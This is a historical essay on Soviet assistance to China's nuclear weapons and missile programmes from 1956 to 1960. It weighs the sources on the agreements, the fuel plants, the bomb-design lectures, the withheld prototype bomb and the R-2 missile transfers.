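Nie and Zhang wrote their letters to get a delay. Nie wanted to make many changes to the 1956 agreement, but the Soviet side was already carrying it out, and he understood from Arkhipov that Moscow would consider a postponement only if the Chinese government proposed one. Zhou approved, and Zhang asked the Soviet government to hold back equipment until the two sides had revised the agreement. This is the earliest known request to stop deliveries of nuclear equipment, and it came from China. Zhang explained that Beijing was still drafting its second five-year plan. Nie may have had another reason. He had asked Arkhipov for help with atomic bombs in June and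 still had no answer when he wrote to Zhou, and it made little sense to buy a plant for bomb-grade uranium without knowing whether anyone would show China how to use the uranium. If Moscow complied and waited for the detailed revision of September 1958, China lost a year at the start that it would badly need in 1960.

Despite the delay, Chinese leaders still wanted Soviet plants. Liu Jie, who later headed the Second Ministry, recalled in his memoirs that Zhou had pressed for Soviet assistance step by step and insisted that China acquire equipment that would make it an independent nuclear power. Roland Timerbaev, a retired Russian ambassador, quotes Liu in an article in the PIR Center's *Yaderny Kontrol Digest №8 1998*.

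### What Moscow promised, and by when

On 24 August 1957 the Soviet embassy in Beijing formally invited a Chinese delegation to Moscow to negotiate on the atomic, missile and aviation industries. Nie took 21 specialists and professors, along with Song Renqiong, the minister responsible for the nuclear industry, and Chen Geng, a vice-chief of the general staff. Liu Jie also took part in the talks, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). After nearly a week the Soviet side produced a draft. The heads of China's defence industry met on 29 September and agreed that it covered everything China needed. On 5 October Zhou cabled Nie to sign.

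In the agreement signed on 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union promised to help China build a complete atomic industry, including research on the bomb and its production. According to Shen and Xia, its main commitments were to sell China industrial equipment for enriching uranium, supply the uranium hexafluoride to start the enrichment plant, help design a test site, train the specialists to run a test, and provide sample missiles and a prototype bomb with drawings. They record only one Chinese request that Moscow refused, which was for technical material on nuclear-powered submarines.

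In the public quarrel that followed, Beijing emphasized the prototype bomb. *Paper Tigers and Nuclear Teeth* quotes China's claim that Moscow had promised "a sample of an atomic bomb and technical data concerning its manufacture". That description omits the enrichment equipment and the uranium hexafluoride, which would have taken China far longer to replace than drawings.

The supplementary agreement of 29 September 1958 made the general promise specific, with detailed terms for each industrial project and completion set for 1959 or 1960. Evgeny Negin, the Soviet bomb designer, had spent part of that summer in China, and his visit may have influenced the agreement. Timerbaev quotes him in the PIR Center digest as saying that his team travelled round the country inspecting factories, told their hosts what was missing and what to do first, and proposed a scheme of cooperation between plants,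 a sort of Chinese Ministry of Medium Machine-Building. In August the Second Ministry had proposed putting military uses of atomic energy ahead of peaceful ones, and the party's Central Committee had approved.

| Soviet commitment | Date due |
|---|---|
| Industrial projects, including the fuel plants | 1959 or 1960 |
| Prototype bomb and its data | June 1959 |
| Uranium hexafluoride for the first enrichment | When the Lanzhou plant was ready to start |
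| Sample missiles and technical material | End of 1961 |

On these dates China would have received a bomb design at about the time it had fuel to put in one. The schedule was more ambitious than China's own plan of March 1957, in which the nuclear ministry aimed for a small but complete industry before 1962. The fuel plants soon fell behind. In the 1959 letter that suspended the prototype, the Soviet leaders cited an estimate by their own experts in China that the country would need at least two more years to produce fissile material, which meant the middle of 1961 at the earliest. Moscow had a motive to give a pessimistic estimate, because it was arguing that China had no use yet for the weapon data, but production took even longer than the estimate suggested.

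### A secret agreement in May 1957?

Ichikawa, following Kulik, dates the secret agreement on a model bomb to 15 May 1957 and says it also covered documents on the reactor. If this was a separate agreement, Moscow promised the bomb before the June crisis in the Soviet leadership, which would rule out the view that Khrushchev was rewarding Mao for his support in that crisis.

The other evidence is against a May agreement. Timerbaev's list of the six agreements, taken from Chinese data, has nothing for May 1957 and puts the promise of a model bomb under 15 October. Nie's letter of 11 July 1957 refers only to the agreement of August 1956. He would hardly have called the next step after enrichment unclear if the Soviets had promised a bomb eight weeks earlier, since as head of the programme he would surely have known. The PIR Center article also draws on the reminiscences of I. S. Glebov, a Soviet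 general who advised the Chinese chief of staff. When Glebov arrived in China in May 1957, he told the Soviet ambassador that Moscow had put off discussing the transfer of aircraft bombs because the question mattered so much for relations with the United States. He was recalling this long afterwards, and he meant finished weapons rather than a model. But it would be odd for Soviet leaders to postpone that discussion in the same month that they agreed to supply a model bomb.

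Kulik's date is almost certainly a mistake for 15 October, since the day of the month and the main promise are the same. Russian writers often give the month in Roman numerals, and V and X are easily confused, which may explain the mistake.

### Uranium from the ground

Under the accord of January 1955, Soviet and Chinese geologists would survey for uranium together, and China would organise mining wherever the ore was worth extracting, using Soviet technology and equipment. Timerbaev calls the bargain mutually beneficial, because the Soviet Union was short of uranium and wanted China's surplus. He says Mao and Stalin had already discussed Chinese ore when Mao was in Moscow in the winter of 1949-50.

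China took control in stages during 1956. On 9 July Moscow proposed leaving the mines to China, and Zhou approved. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's memorandum on the matter is dated 17 August, the day Li Fuchun signed the industrial agreement. Shen and Xia base their account of the revision on these documents. Timerbaev also lists an agreement of 19 December 1956 that placed the joint prospecting under Chinese jurisdiction. The dates are consistent if the December agreement formalised what the two governments had settled in the summer. Soviet investment ended, but Soviet experts stayed in their posts and Moscow kept selling China equipment.

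Because of the change, by the time of the cutoff Moscow owned no share of the mines that it could withdraw. It still provided a good deal of skilled help. In 1958, two years after the handover, it sent 43 uranium geologists. A. A. Zadikyan, chief engineer of one of the nuclear ministry's directorates, advised on prospecting, mining and the rest of the industry from 1956 to 1960. When the Soviet geologists left, China kept the deposits they had mapped and the Chinese prospectors who had worked alongside them.

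A small weapons programme does not need much ore. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that a state might make a bomb from 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of this isotope. If an enrichment plant leaves 0.3 of that 0.7 per cent behind, it recovers roughly 4 grams from each kilogram of natural uranium, so 25 kilograms requires about six tonnes. Ore with one part of uranium per thousand would yield that amount from some 6,000 tonnes of rock, the output of a modest mine. China could therefore supply enough of its own ore for a first bomb quite early, and processing the uranium afterwards was the harder task.

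### Mills, conversion and fuel elements

The six agreements also covered the mills that extract uranium from ore and the chemical works that convert it. According to Shen and Xia, Soviet specialists took charge of the preliminary design and the key technical design throughout the industry, while the Chinese side did the construction and the auxiliary design. Soviet advisers also helped choose sites, installed and adjusted equipment, explained its documentation and trained the operators. Some worked at the Beijing Institute of Nuclear Engineering Design, where eight remained in the summer of 1960.

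Soviet planners evidently did not expect Chinese conversion works to be ready in time for the enrichment plant, since they promised to supply the first hexafluoride themselves. On the figures above, the six tonnes of uranium needed for one bomb would make about nine tonnes of hexafluoride. The promise would have let the Lanzhou plant start without waiting for a conversion works, but it also made the start depend on a Soviet shipment. In the end, China had to make the material itself, according to the passage of the official Chinese history that Ichikawa cites.

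Fuel elements are the pieces of uranium that go into a reactor, each sealed in a metal jacket that keeps the coolant away from the uranium and holds in the radioactive products of fission. A large plutonium reactor needs a great many of them; the first Soviet one, which started in 1948, held about 150 tonnes of uranium. The Soviet Union had supplied the fuel for the reactor at Tuoli, so running that reactor taught Chinese engineers little about making fuel elements.

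Soviet help seems to have been weakest on the fuel-element plant. The Chinese scholars Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng found that China had to work out the plant's design, process, equipment manufacture and installation by itself. Shen and Xia cite this finding when they describe the damage done by the Soviet withdrawal, so Soviet engineers may have begun some of the design and left it unfinished. But with so much left to do, they cannot have handed over much that was ready to use. It is harder to tell whether they were withholding the technology or had not reached it by mid-1959.

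### The diffusion plant at Lanzhou

Construction of the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, an industrial city on the Yellow River, began in 1958. It was modelled on the first Soviet diffusion plant, in the Urals. In April 1956 the two governments had agreed to build a railway to Lanzhou from Aktogay, in Soviet Kazakhstan. Shen and Xia connect the railway with moving equipment to the test site at Lop Nor, but they also cite a Chinese author who points out that China did not choose the site until May 1958. The railway did not help deliver the Lanzhou plant, because the Chinese and Soviet tracks did not meet at that part of the border until decades later, so heavy machinery from the Soviet Union must have taken a longer route.

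Soviet engineers shipped the diffusion machines and oversaw their installation. Ichikawa takes this from Negin and Smirnov and checks it against the official Chinese history, which does not explicitly describe Soviet diffusion machines but includes a photograph of an "isotope separation apparatus". He finds it similar to a Soviet diffusion machine of the type called OK. The resemblance alone would be weak evidence, but the 1957 agreement included the sale of enrichment equipment, and even the official history records that the main body of the plant was basically complete when the Soviet Union cancelled the agreement and stopped its support. The history is probably referring to 1960 rather than June 1959, because five Soviet specialists were still in charge of installing equipment at Lanzhou in July 1960, and in the 1959 letter Moscow had offered to concentrate its experts on the nuclear industry,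 including the production of fissile material, while it held back the bomb.

According to Liu and Liu, whom Shen and Xia quote, the Soviet Union did not transfer its advanced technology for the diffusion plant or for its most important part, the porous barriers. The barriers need extremely fine, even pores and must withstand uranium hexafluoride, which attacks many metals and reacts violently with moisture. They were also the most troublesome part of the diffusion plant that the Americans built at Oak Ridge during the war.

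Liu and Liu's claim seems to contradict the evidence that Soviet diffusion machines stood at Lanzhou. Most likely, China received the equipment but not the knowledge of how to make it. The machines could not separate anything without barriers, so the Soviet Union presumably either delivered them with barriers fitted or meant to supply the barriers separately. In either case, Chinese engineers could learn to run the plant but could not replace a damaged barrier or build a second plant. Khrushchev's 1964 claim that the Soviet Union had given China the equipment was therefore true but incomplete, and the Chinese historians are also right that Moscow kept the most valuable part of the technology to itself. Of all the gaps in Soviet help with the fuel plants, the barrier looks most clearly deliberate, because nothing in the timetable prevented Soviet engineers from explaining it.

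### The magnets from Moscow

Ichikawa also reports that the Soviet Union sent China an electromagnetic separator with 250 tons of electromagnets. Soviet workers had dismantled it at the Atomic Energy Institute in Moscow, which was later named after its director, Igor Kurchatov.

An electromagnetic separator, unlike a diffusion plant, gives uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them through a magnetic field, which bends their path into a curve. For atoms with the same charge and energy, the radius of the curve grows with the square root of the mass, so uranium-238 follows a curve about 0.6 per cent wider than uranium-235. After a half-circle with a radius of one metre, the two beams land about 13 millimetres apart, far enough for separate containers to catch them. A single pass therefore separates the isotopes far better than a diffusion barrier does. But the beams carry very little material,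 so the wartime American plant at Oak Ridge ran more than a thousand such machines.

One separator could have produced small, very pure samples of uranium isotopes for physicists' measurements and given Chinese staff practice with a second enrichment method, but it could not have supplied a weapons programme. The Soviet bomb project had relied on electromagnetic machines around 1950, when its first diffusion plant could not yet reach bomb grade, and a cautious planner might have wanted the same backup for Lanzhou. But by the late 1950s diffusion worked well in the Soviet Union, so the institute could probably spare the separator. Nie later complained that on advanced weapons the Soviet side wanted China to copy third-line or outdated equipment, and a second-hand separator would have fitted that complaint.

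The evidence for this separator is weaker than the evidence for the diffusion plant. Ichikawa relies on Negin and Smirnov, who may have relied on Vorobyev's recollections. The official Chinese history does not describe the separator, and the photograph Ichikawa compares with Soviet equipment shows a diffusion machine. The story is still believable because it includes the magnets' weight and origin, and there is no obvious reason to invent it.

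### The plutonium reactor and the reprocessing plant

The agreements also covered a plutonium production reactor and a reprocessing plant. The reactor had to be much larger than the one at Tuoli. At the same yield of a little under one gram of plutonium per megawatt per day, a 100-megawatt reactor running 300 days a year makes a little under 30 kilograms, enough for about three bombs by the International Atomic Energy Agency's measure.

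The Soviet Union had delivered little of what China needed to make plutonium by the time it stopped its assistance. According to Ichikawa's translation of the official Chinese history, workers had only just finished digging and pouring the concrete for the reactor's foundations, and the decision on the reprocessing plant was still pending. Ichikawa supposes that this partly explains why China made its first bomb from uranium. He is probably right, though the preference for uranium may have been older. In July 1957, before China had a route to either enriched uranium or plutonium, Nie wrote to Zhou about what should come after enriched uranium and did not mention plutonium.

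The best explanation for the state of these two plants is that Soviet aid ended before work on reprocessing was due, and their state does not prove that Moscow was withholding them. A reprocessing plant cannot operate until a reactor has produced used fuel, and the reactor cannot start until a fuel-element plant has supplied it, so any sensible schedule would put reprocessing last. Soviet chemists had also helped their colleagues at Tuoli extract a small quantity of plutonium, which they would hardly have done under orders to keep the whole subject secret. At Lanzhou, by contrast, Soviet engineers had the barrier to hand but did not teach the Chinese how to make it.

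### How many specialists came

Four counts of the Soviet nuclear specialists in China range from 154 to more than 1,000, because each covers different people.

| Figure | Who is counted | Period |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | Soviet specialists who worked in the Second Ministry, as a former vice-minister remembered | The years of Soviet aid |
| 640 | Specialists who helped the nuclear programme, from Russian sources | The whole programme |
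| 233 | Experts who took part in the initial design and construction of nuclear plants | July 1955 to the end of 1959 |
| 111 and 43 | Experts from Glavatom, the main Soviet atomic administration, and uranium geologists | Sent in 1958 |

The figure of 111 Glavatom experts covers only 1958, the year work at Lanzhou began. If all of them are among the 233 designers and builders, nearly half of that group arrived that year. The 43 geologists are probably not among the 233, since prospecting is neither plant design nor construction. Vorobyev and the other teachers at Tuoli are most likely not included either, nor are leading physicists such as Abram Alikhanov and Dmitry Blokhintsev, who according to Timerbaev came only on short visits. The figure of 640 is large enough to include all these groups as well as the weapon designers.

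The largest figure is the least reliable, because Yuan Chenglong gave it from memory in an article published in 2002 and it is a round number. He may have counted people who came twice, or fitters who stayed for a few weeks to set up a machine. But he may be right, and written records may miss some people. A former employee of the Foreign Experts' Bureau, which coordinated the specialists' routine activities, told Shen and Xia that those working on sensitive technology stopped taking part in the bureau's activities after the 1957 agreement. A historian using the bureau's papers might therefore undercount the people who mattered most to the bomb. The safest figures are 640 for the whole programme and 233 for the plants.

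Even the largest count of Soviet nuclear specialists is small compared with the total Soviet presence in China. M. S. Kapitsa, who was long in charge of Soviet policy towards China, put the total at more than 10,000 experts in all fields over the 1950s and 1960s, as Timerbaev reports in the PIR Center digest. The number was also small for the amount of work. The agreements provided for 30 nuclear industrial projects, so the 233 designers and builders averaged fewer than eight per project. They could draw up plans, supervise and correct mistakes, but nearly all the people who built the plants and installed the machines were Chinese.

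## Weapons lectures, the promised bomb prototype and missiles

Most of the Soviet specialists in China worked on mines, plants and reactors, while a much smaller group provided knowledge of the bomb itself. On 18 June 1958 Arzamas-16, the closed town about 400 kilometres east of Moscow where Soviet scientists designed nuclear warheads, sent some of its staff to China. Ichikawa, drawing on Negin and Smirnov's article, dates their departure from China to 2 August. Shen and Xia name three lecturers: Evgeny Negin, who held one of the centre's most senior posts, Victor Gavrilov and Nikolay Maslov. The visit lasted 45 days, part of which Negin's group spent touring factories, so the teaching can have taken only a few weeks.

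On 21 June Mao told an enlarged meeting of the Central Military Commission, the party body that controls the armed forces, that the atom bomb was "not really a big deal". He said China would make atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles, and that ten years of effort would be enough.

The Nuclear Museum, which follows a book by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American weapons programme, seems to place the departure of Negin's delegation after May 1959, when Khrushchev decided to stop passing atomic secrets to China. That would mean the Soviet Union broke off the lectures. By Negin's own dates, the lecturers finished and went home ten months before that decision. His dates are safer to rely on because he was there, and because three lecturers with one old design to explain had no reason to stay for a year.

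### What the designers taught

Before the group left, Nikolay Pavlov, who ran one of the chief directorates of the Ministry of Medium Machine-Building, told its members that the Chinese wanted to produce the bomb and that "we should tell them how to do it". The detailed orders, however, allowed each expert to lecture only on the part of the 1951 bomb design he had been responsible for. Someone on the Soviet side proposed sharing a more advanced device, but the leadership refused.

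Within those limits, the three men divided the subject. Gavrilov explained the general physics of the bomb, paying special attention to critical mass and the blast wave. Negin covered the explosive charge and the principles of its construction. Working from a diagram of the charge, Maslov showed how it sat inside the bomb's outer casing, then explained what devices the automatic equipment contained and what they were for. Ichikawa adds that the visitors taught their hosts how such bombs are assembled.

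Restricting the lectures to the 1951 bomb hurt China less than it might seem. By 1958 the Soviet Union had been testing nuclear weapons for nine years and had hydrogen bombs, so the 1951 design was well out of date by Soviet standards. But it worked, and a country trying to build its first bomb needs a working design. The rule that each man should keep to his own part probably mattered more, because nobody could lecture on a part of the bomb that no one in the group had worked on.

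Soviet and Chinese participants remembered the results differently. Negin and Smirnov write that the mission "had done almost everything" by the time it went home, but acknowledge that some mysteries remained for the Chinese. Shen and Xia report that the specialists later recalled satisfying the Chinese as far as their orders and knowledge allowed. That claim does not cover anything Moscow had forbidden them to share or anything they had never worked on.

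Nie Rongzhen complained that the Soviet side gave its aid with reservations because it meant to stay well ahead. In his memoirs, however, he says Soviet help was crucial to starting and speeding up the weapons programme, above all in missiles and building the test site. He does not single out bomb design. Cui and Wang similarly conclude that, overall, the technology supplied related to every step of making a bomb but lacked essential details and equipment.

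These accounts differ more over how useful the lectures were than over what happened in them. The rule about the 1951 design, which comes from the Soviet side, is good evidence for Nie's view of Soviet intentions. Pavlov's instructions are equally good evidence that the lecturers meant to teach their audience something real. Moscow most likely decided to give China an old bomb and to explain it honestly.

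It is much less certain what the listeners could write down and keep. Under the 1957 agreement the drawings and technical data were to arrive with the prototype bomb, so after 2 August the Chinese had only their notes and their memories of what the three men had said and sketched. They kept some figures, because Chinese theorists later spent months checking their own calculations against one of them. Without a full set of drawings to compare it with, and with the lecturer back in Arzamas-16, they could check a figure for copying errors only by working it out from the beginning.

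In the same year the Soviet Union gave the military engineering institute at Harbin, in the north-east, a programme on protection against nuclear weapons. It dealt with protecting soldiers in a nuclear attack, not with building a bomb.

### What the experts were allowed to say

The designers from Arzamas-16 had a clear rule, but many other Soviet specialists did not. The unbriefed teachers had said little for fear of punishment, and Shen and Xia describe the same fear among specialists posted to confidential units. What a Chinese engineer learned therefore depended partly on his Soviet colleague's willingness to risk punishment.

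Vorobyev was caught between the Chinese colleagues he worked with every day and the party officials who had posted him to Beijing. The questions about nuclear submarines that Meng Gefei remembered were hard for him because of the negotiations between the two governments. Soviet negotiators had refused to provide technical material on the subject during the talks on the 1957 agreement. A month later, according to Pantsov and Pivovarov, China asked again and Moscow agreed to help at some point in the future. Vorobyev's hosts could reasonably think that the subject was now open, but nobody had authorised him to discuss it.

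Vorobyev could speak more freely when a senior figure told him to. He lectured on fusion in the summer of 1958 at Kurchatov's request. These lectures sound like the most sensitive thing he taught, but Kurchatov had himself lectured British scientists at Harwell in April 1956 on controlled fusion, the attempt to use the reaction as a source of energy. If Vorobyev kept to controlled fusion, he was telling the Chinese academicians things that Western physicists already knew.

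Soviet officers who taught missile crews worked under a stricter rule. Major General Aleksandr Savel'ev went to China for about a year in the autumn of 1959 to run the training of Chinese soldiers on missile equipment. Before he left, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, told him to lecture only on equipment that the Soviet Union had already delivered and to keep anything else he knew to himself. If in doubt, he was to ask Moscow over a special line at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, and he was to contact Nedelin personally about the most sensitive matters.

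Savel'ev soon disagreed with Vorobyev about whether he could lecture on anything beyond tactical missiles, and asked for a ruling. Nedelin replied, "Don't offer any response to questions raised by the Chinese", and warned that an answer might give away state secrets, deliberately or not. If this Vorobyev was the physicist, the dispute must have happened within a few weeks, because he left China that November.

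Shen and Xia use this exchange to illustrate the limits on Soviet aid in general, but it is weaker evidence for 1957 and 1958 because it took place several months after the 1959 letter, when Moscow had become much more guarded. Nie thought that the Soviets had kept to their agreements until the middle of 1958 and then tightened control. The instructions fit his dating, since Pavlov told people in 1958 to explain the bomb and Nedelin told a man in 1959 not to answer questions.

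Because Nedelin's rule tied the lectures to the equipment, Moscow could limit what Chinese officers learned by choosing what to ship, without forbidding any teaching. The 1957 agreement had the same effect on the bomb, perhaps unintentionally. The drawings and data were to be sent with the prototype, so a delay to the prototype delayed them too.

### The prototype waits for an order

The Chinese and Soviet documents call the promised bomb a "teaching model", but it may have been more than a classroom dummy. Cui and Wang, who appear to follow a history by Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, write that the Soviet side later dismantled a fully assembled bomb it had prepared for China. They do not say whether it contained fissile material. With a fissile core it would have been a usable weapon, but even without one it would have shown Chinese engineers how every part fitted together.

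On 24 April 1958 Khrushchev wrote to Zhou Enlai that the Soviet government had assigned its foreign aid commission to hand over the prototype and its technical material, and assured him that the commission would act quickly. Shen and Xia take this as proof that he still supported the Chinese weapons programme that spring. Cui and Wang believe that he was already having second thoughts. In their account, Soviet leaders had begun in early 1958 to worry about Chinese claims to Soviet territory and to think it unwise to hand over a bomb. Anastas Mikoyan openly opposed the handover, while Nikolai Bulganin, the premier, favoured it. After Khrushchev pushed Bulganin aside in March, he moved towards Mikoyan's view and proposed a delay.

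Cui and Wang cite no document for this disagreement, and they get one detail wrong, since Bulganin lost the premiership in March 1958 but stayed in the party's top body until September. The April letter, by contrast, survives in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's archive, though its friendly tone does not prove that Khrushchev had no doubts. In his introduction to the Wilson Center documents, Jersild cites another letter from Khrushchev to Zhou, dated 4 April, in which Khrushchev bluntly announced that he would seek disarmament and arms control agreements with the United States and Britain. Within three weeks, Khrushchev had told Zhou that he wanted to limit nuclear weapons and that he would soon send China one.

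Cui and Wang also cite Khrushchev's secret visit to Beijing from 31 July to 3 August. They write that Mao asked for help with the bomb and Khrushchev again refused. He argued that if the Soviet Union gave China bombs, the Americans would give bombs to West Germany. He also said that Soviet weapons could protect China, and that making its own would be ruinously expensive and use up all the country's electricity.

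Part of this probably belongs to an earlier visit. For the argument about West Germany, Cui and Wang rely on the memoirs of Dmitri Shepilov, a former foreign minister. Khrushchev had thrown him out of the leadership in June 1957, so he cannot have heard what was said in Beijing in 1958. He had, however, gone there with Khrushchev in 1954, when Mao also asked for help and Khrushchev also pointed to the cost. For the remark about electricity they cite Nikolai Fedorenko, a Soviet diplomat and China specialist, and there the 1958 date is more plausible. If Khrushchev did make the remark then, he was telling Mao not to bother with the bomb when Soviet designers had just spent the summer explaining it to Chinese engineers. Negin's group flew home on 2 August, in the middle of the visit. Khrushchev could refuse to hand over finished weapons and still allow lectures, but the contrast suggests that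 he was uneasy about a policy his own ministry was carrying out in good faith.

Meanwhile the Soviet side was asking China to prepare for the delivery. It first told the Chinese to build a special storeroom, then said the finished building was not secure enough. The Chinese introduced much stricter precautions, which Soviet security specialists approved. In October 1958, in reply to a query from Beijing, the Soviet side said it would deliver the prototype and the technical material.

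Shen and Xia see the storeroom as one of several pretexts for delay after Khrushchev had turned against the agreement. They place his change of mind after the Taiwan Strait crisis, which began in late August, but they describe the storeroom's construction, rejection and approval before the October reply. If the events happened in that order, China hardly had time between August and October to build a storeroom, fail an inspection, improve the security and pass. The demands must have started earlier, when Khrushchev was still promising to act quickly. He may already have been stalling, as Cui and Wang's account would suggest. But security officers would have insisted on a safe building for any secret device, and their eventual approval of this one counts against the idea that they were under orders to keep finding faults.

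The ministry went on as though the delivery would take place. An oral history in the Russian magazine *Itogi* (1996) describes how workers loaded the prototype and its documents into two or three sealed railway cars, which Soviet security men guarded day and night. The cars stood for about half a year because nobody gave the order to send or unload them. Chinese officials and Soviet specialists working in China kept asking about the shipment. In 1959 Aleksandr Churin, the first deputy minister of Medium Machine-Building, telephoned the party's Central Committee and asked for a decision.

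This recollection dates from nearly four decades later, and the number of cars in it is uncertain, but it fits the other evidence well. Half a year before Churin's call would put the loading around the end of 1958, shortly after the October promise. It also explains why Soviet specialists in China joined in the requests, since as far as they knew the agreement was still in force. By early 1959 no technical obstacle remained, and whether the prototype was sent depended entirely on Khrushchev. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet party replied to China in a letter, available in English from the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959), and kept the prototype in the Soviet Union.

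### The missiles that did arrive

China asked for missiles at the same time as it asked for the bomb. In September and October 1957, while Nie's delegation was in Moscow, officials of the Soviet Ministry of Defence Industry met a Chinese group led by Qian Xuesen. Qian, who headed China's missile research academy, had earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology and worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, so he could compare Soviet rockets with American ones. The records that Jersild translated are mostly about practical matters such as the quality of Soviet blueprints, the training of technicians and who would pay. But Wang Yi, from the Chinese general staff, told the Soviet officials that the "best alternative" would be simply to supply a guided missile that could carry an atomic bomb.

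The Soviet Union sent China the R-2, an improved version of the R-1, which was a copy of the German V-2. The R-2 had a range of about 600 kilometres. According to Shen and Xia, the Soviet army had already retired it. On 26 November 1957 Major General Victor Shevchenko, the acting chief Soviet military adviser, told the Chinese that two trains with 60 railway cars of missiles and equipment were on their way. The trains reached the border station at Manzhouli on 20 December, just over two months after the two governments signed the 1957 agreement.

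Jersild, like Pantsov and Pivovarov, dates the transfer to January 1958 instead. They probably mean the handover of the missiles rather than the border crossing, because a Chinese artillery unit began training on the missiles on 11 January. Both accounts also put the number of missiles at two, so most of the 60 cars must have carried launching, fuelling and testing equipment. A few days after the trains arrived, a Soviet team under Major General Gaidukov came to Beijing, helped to choose a site for a missile range and designed the range.

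Qian told the soldiers that what they had been given was "not advanced" but that "for us, it is a teaching tool." The Soviet Union sent 103 specialists to teach operation and deployment for three months. The trainees included 533 apprentices and 150 probationers, whom the instructors divided into 23 groups by subject. Shen and Xia describe the teaching as one-to-one. That cannot have been literally true, since there were nearly seven trainees for every instructor, but the instruction was clearly practical and used real equipment. After the three months the Chinese ran the training themselves, and by 24 July 1,357 soldiers could work with the missiles. That is about twice the 683 apprentices and probationers, so the first Chinese trainees had evidently begun to teach others.

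The missile and bomb courses overlapped. In July 1958 Chinese soldiers were finishing six months of training on a missile they could take apart, which let them correct their misunderstandings. Chinese engineers elsewhere were still waiting for the prototype bomb, and were listening to three visitors describe a weapon that none of the engineers had seen.

More missiles followed. The Soviet Union delivered anti-aircraft missiles in November 1958 and, before April 1959, ground-to-ship missiles for the Chinese navy.

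| Missiles | Arrival | Soviet specialists | Chinese units and trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-2, surface-to-surface | 20 December 1957 | 103 | 1,357 soldiers by 24 July 1958 |
| Surface-to-air, four sets | 27 and 29 November 1958 | 95 | 464 people, including three battalions, by April 1959 |
| Ground-to-ship | Before April 1959 | No figure | Equipment for two companies |

Two of the four anti-aircraft sets went to the air force, one to a test base, and one to Qian's academy for its engineers to copy. In September 1958 the Chinese air force opened a missile school on Soviet advice, with twelve Soviet specialists on its staff.

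Training on the anti-aircraft missiles began on 21 December 1958. A Soviet missile battalion guided the Chinese units through 17 theoretical subjects and practical work on the weapons, and by April 1959 all the Chinese crews had passed their live firing tests. On 7 October 1959 a battalion under Yue Zhenhua shot down a Taiwanese RB-57D, an American-built high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, over Beijing. Liu Yalou, the air force commander, later said that his men had fought the battle "completely according to what the Soviet advisors had taught us". By the time of the shootdown, the Soviet Union had refused to send the prototype bomb.

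Nie's complaint about outdated equipment was fair for the R-2 and the 1951 bomb design, but not for the anti-aircraft missile, which had entered Soviet service only about a year before it reached Beijing. The Soviet leadership seems to have been more generous with purely defensive weapons than with weapons that could start a war. It also offered China material on the R-12, a newer missile with more than three times the range of the R-2, but that offer became caught up in the quarrels of late 1958.

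The missile transfer also benefited from its timing. The R-2s left the Soviet Union within weeks of the agreement, when relations were at their best and Khrushchev had just received Mao's support. The prototype was not due until June 1959. Once the missiles were in China and Chinese crews could work with them, Moscow had no practical way to take them back. On 5 November 1960, less than three months after the last Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home, China launched its first short-range ballistic missile, a copy of the R-2.

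## How Moscow cut off its aid, 1958-60

Relations between Moscow and Beijing looked excellent in the spring of 1958. Pantsov and Pivovarov put the number of Soviet specialists in China at 2,419, and in May Zhou Enlai asked for help with another 48 industrial projects, worth almost 400 million roubles. Little more than two years later, Khrushchev had recalled all the specialists. He reached that decision gradually, after a quarrel about ships and radio masts, a crisis over Taiwan and a long dispute about how communists should deal with the United States.

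### A radio station and a fleet

On 18 April 1958 the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, proposed to his Chinese counterpart, Peng Dehuai, that the two countries build a powerful long-wave radio station in China by 1962. Both navies needed one to reach submarines in the Pacific. Moscow offered to pay 70 per cent of the cost, an estimated 110 million roubles. Chinese officers had raised the idea the previous November, and Mao wanted the station, but he did not want the Soviet Union to own part of it. He insisted that "the money must be paid by China", though the Soviet navy could also use the station. Peng told Malinovsky this on 12 June and again on 21 July, and the Soviet side gave way.

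The argument about the navy was worse. On 28 June Zhou asked Moscow to help China build warships, including submarines. Khrushchev had just decided that missiles had made large surface ships obsolete, and his government was scrapping 250 of its own vessels. He preferred to discuss submarines and how they could use China's long open coast against the United States. His ambassador, Pavel Yudin, presented this to Mao on the evening of 21 July as a proposal for a joint fleet, shared equally and based in Chinese ports. Mao asked who would command it, and Yudin could not say. Mao told him that the Soviet leaders were no different from Stalin, and summoned him the next morning for another meeting, which lasted five hours.

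Khrushchev later claimed that Yudin had garbled the message. Pantsov and Pivovarov leave the question open, because no record survives of what Khrushchev told Yudin. A letter that Mikoyan drafted a few days earlier proposed only a high-level meeting about China's navy, which gives Khrushchev's claim a little support. Khrushchev flew to Beijing on 31 July to settle the matter in person.

In 1963 the Chinese government linked these quarrels to the bomb. *Moscow and Arms Control* (Clemens 1965), which uses the two governments' published attacks on each other as evidence about nuclear policy, quotes a Chinese statement that in 1958 Moscow made "unreasonable demands designed to bring China under Soviet military control", and that Moscow refused to supply the prototype bomb not long after China rejected them. The dates do not support a close connection, because Negin and his colleagues from Arzamas-16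 kept lecturing about the bomb throughout July, and in October Moscow renewed its promise of the prototype.

The Soviet leadership showed one sign of caution on 30 June, when it approved instructions for talks with a Chinese military delegation. These forbade the defence ministry to discuss military uses of radioactive substances or to show working models of atomic weapons. But the bomb designers were already in China and worked for a different ministry, so the ban may only have kept the military out of the physicists' work.

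### Jinmen and the Sidewinder

On 23 August 1958 Chinese artillery began shelling Jinmen, an island close to the mainland that Taiwan's Nationalist government controlled. Mao had not consulted Khrushchev, who had left Beijing less than three weeks earlier. Under their 1950 treaty each country had to help the other with all the means at its disposal if a third country attacked, so an American strike on China could have drawn the Soviet Union into a nuclear war. In September Moscow declared in two public statements that its nuclear weapons protected China. Khrushchev later complained to Mao in person that he, an ally, did not know what China would do the next day.

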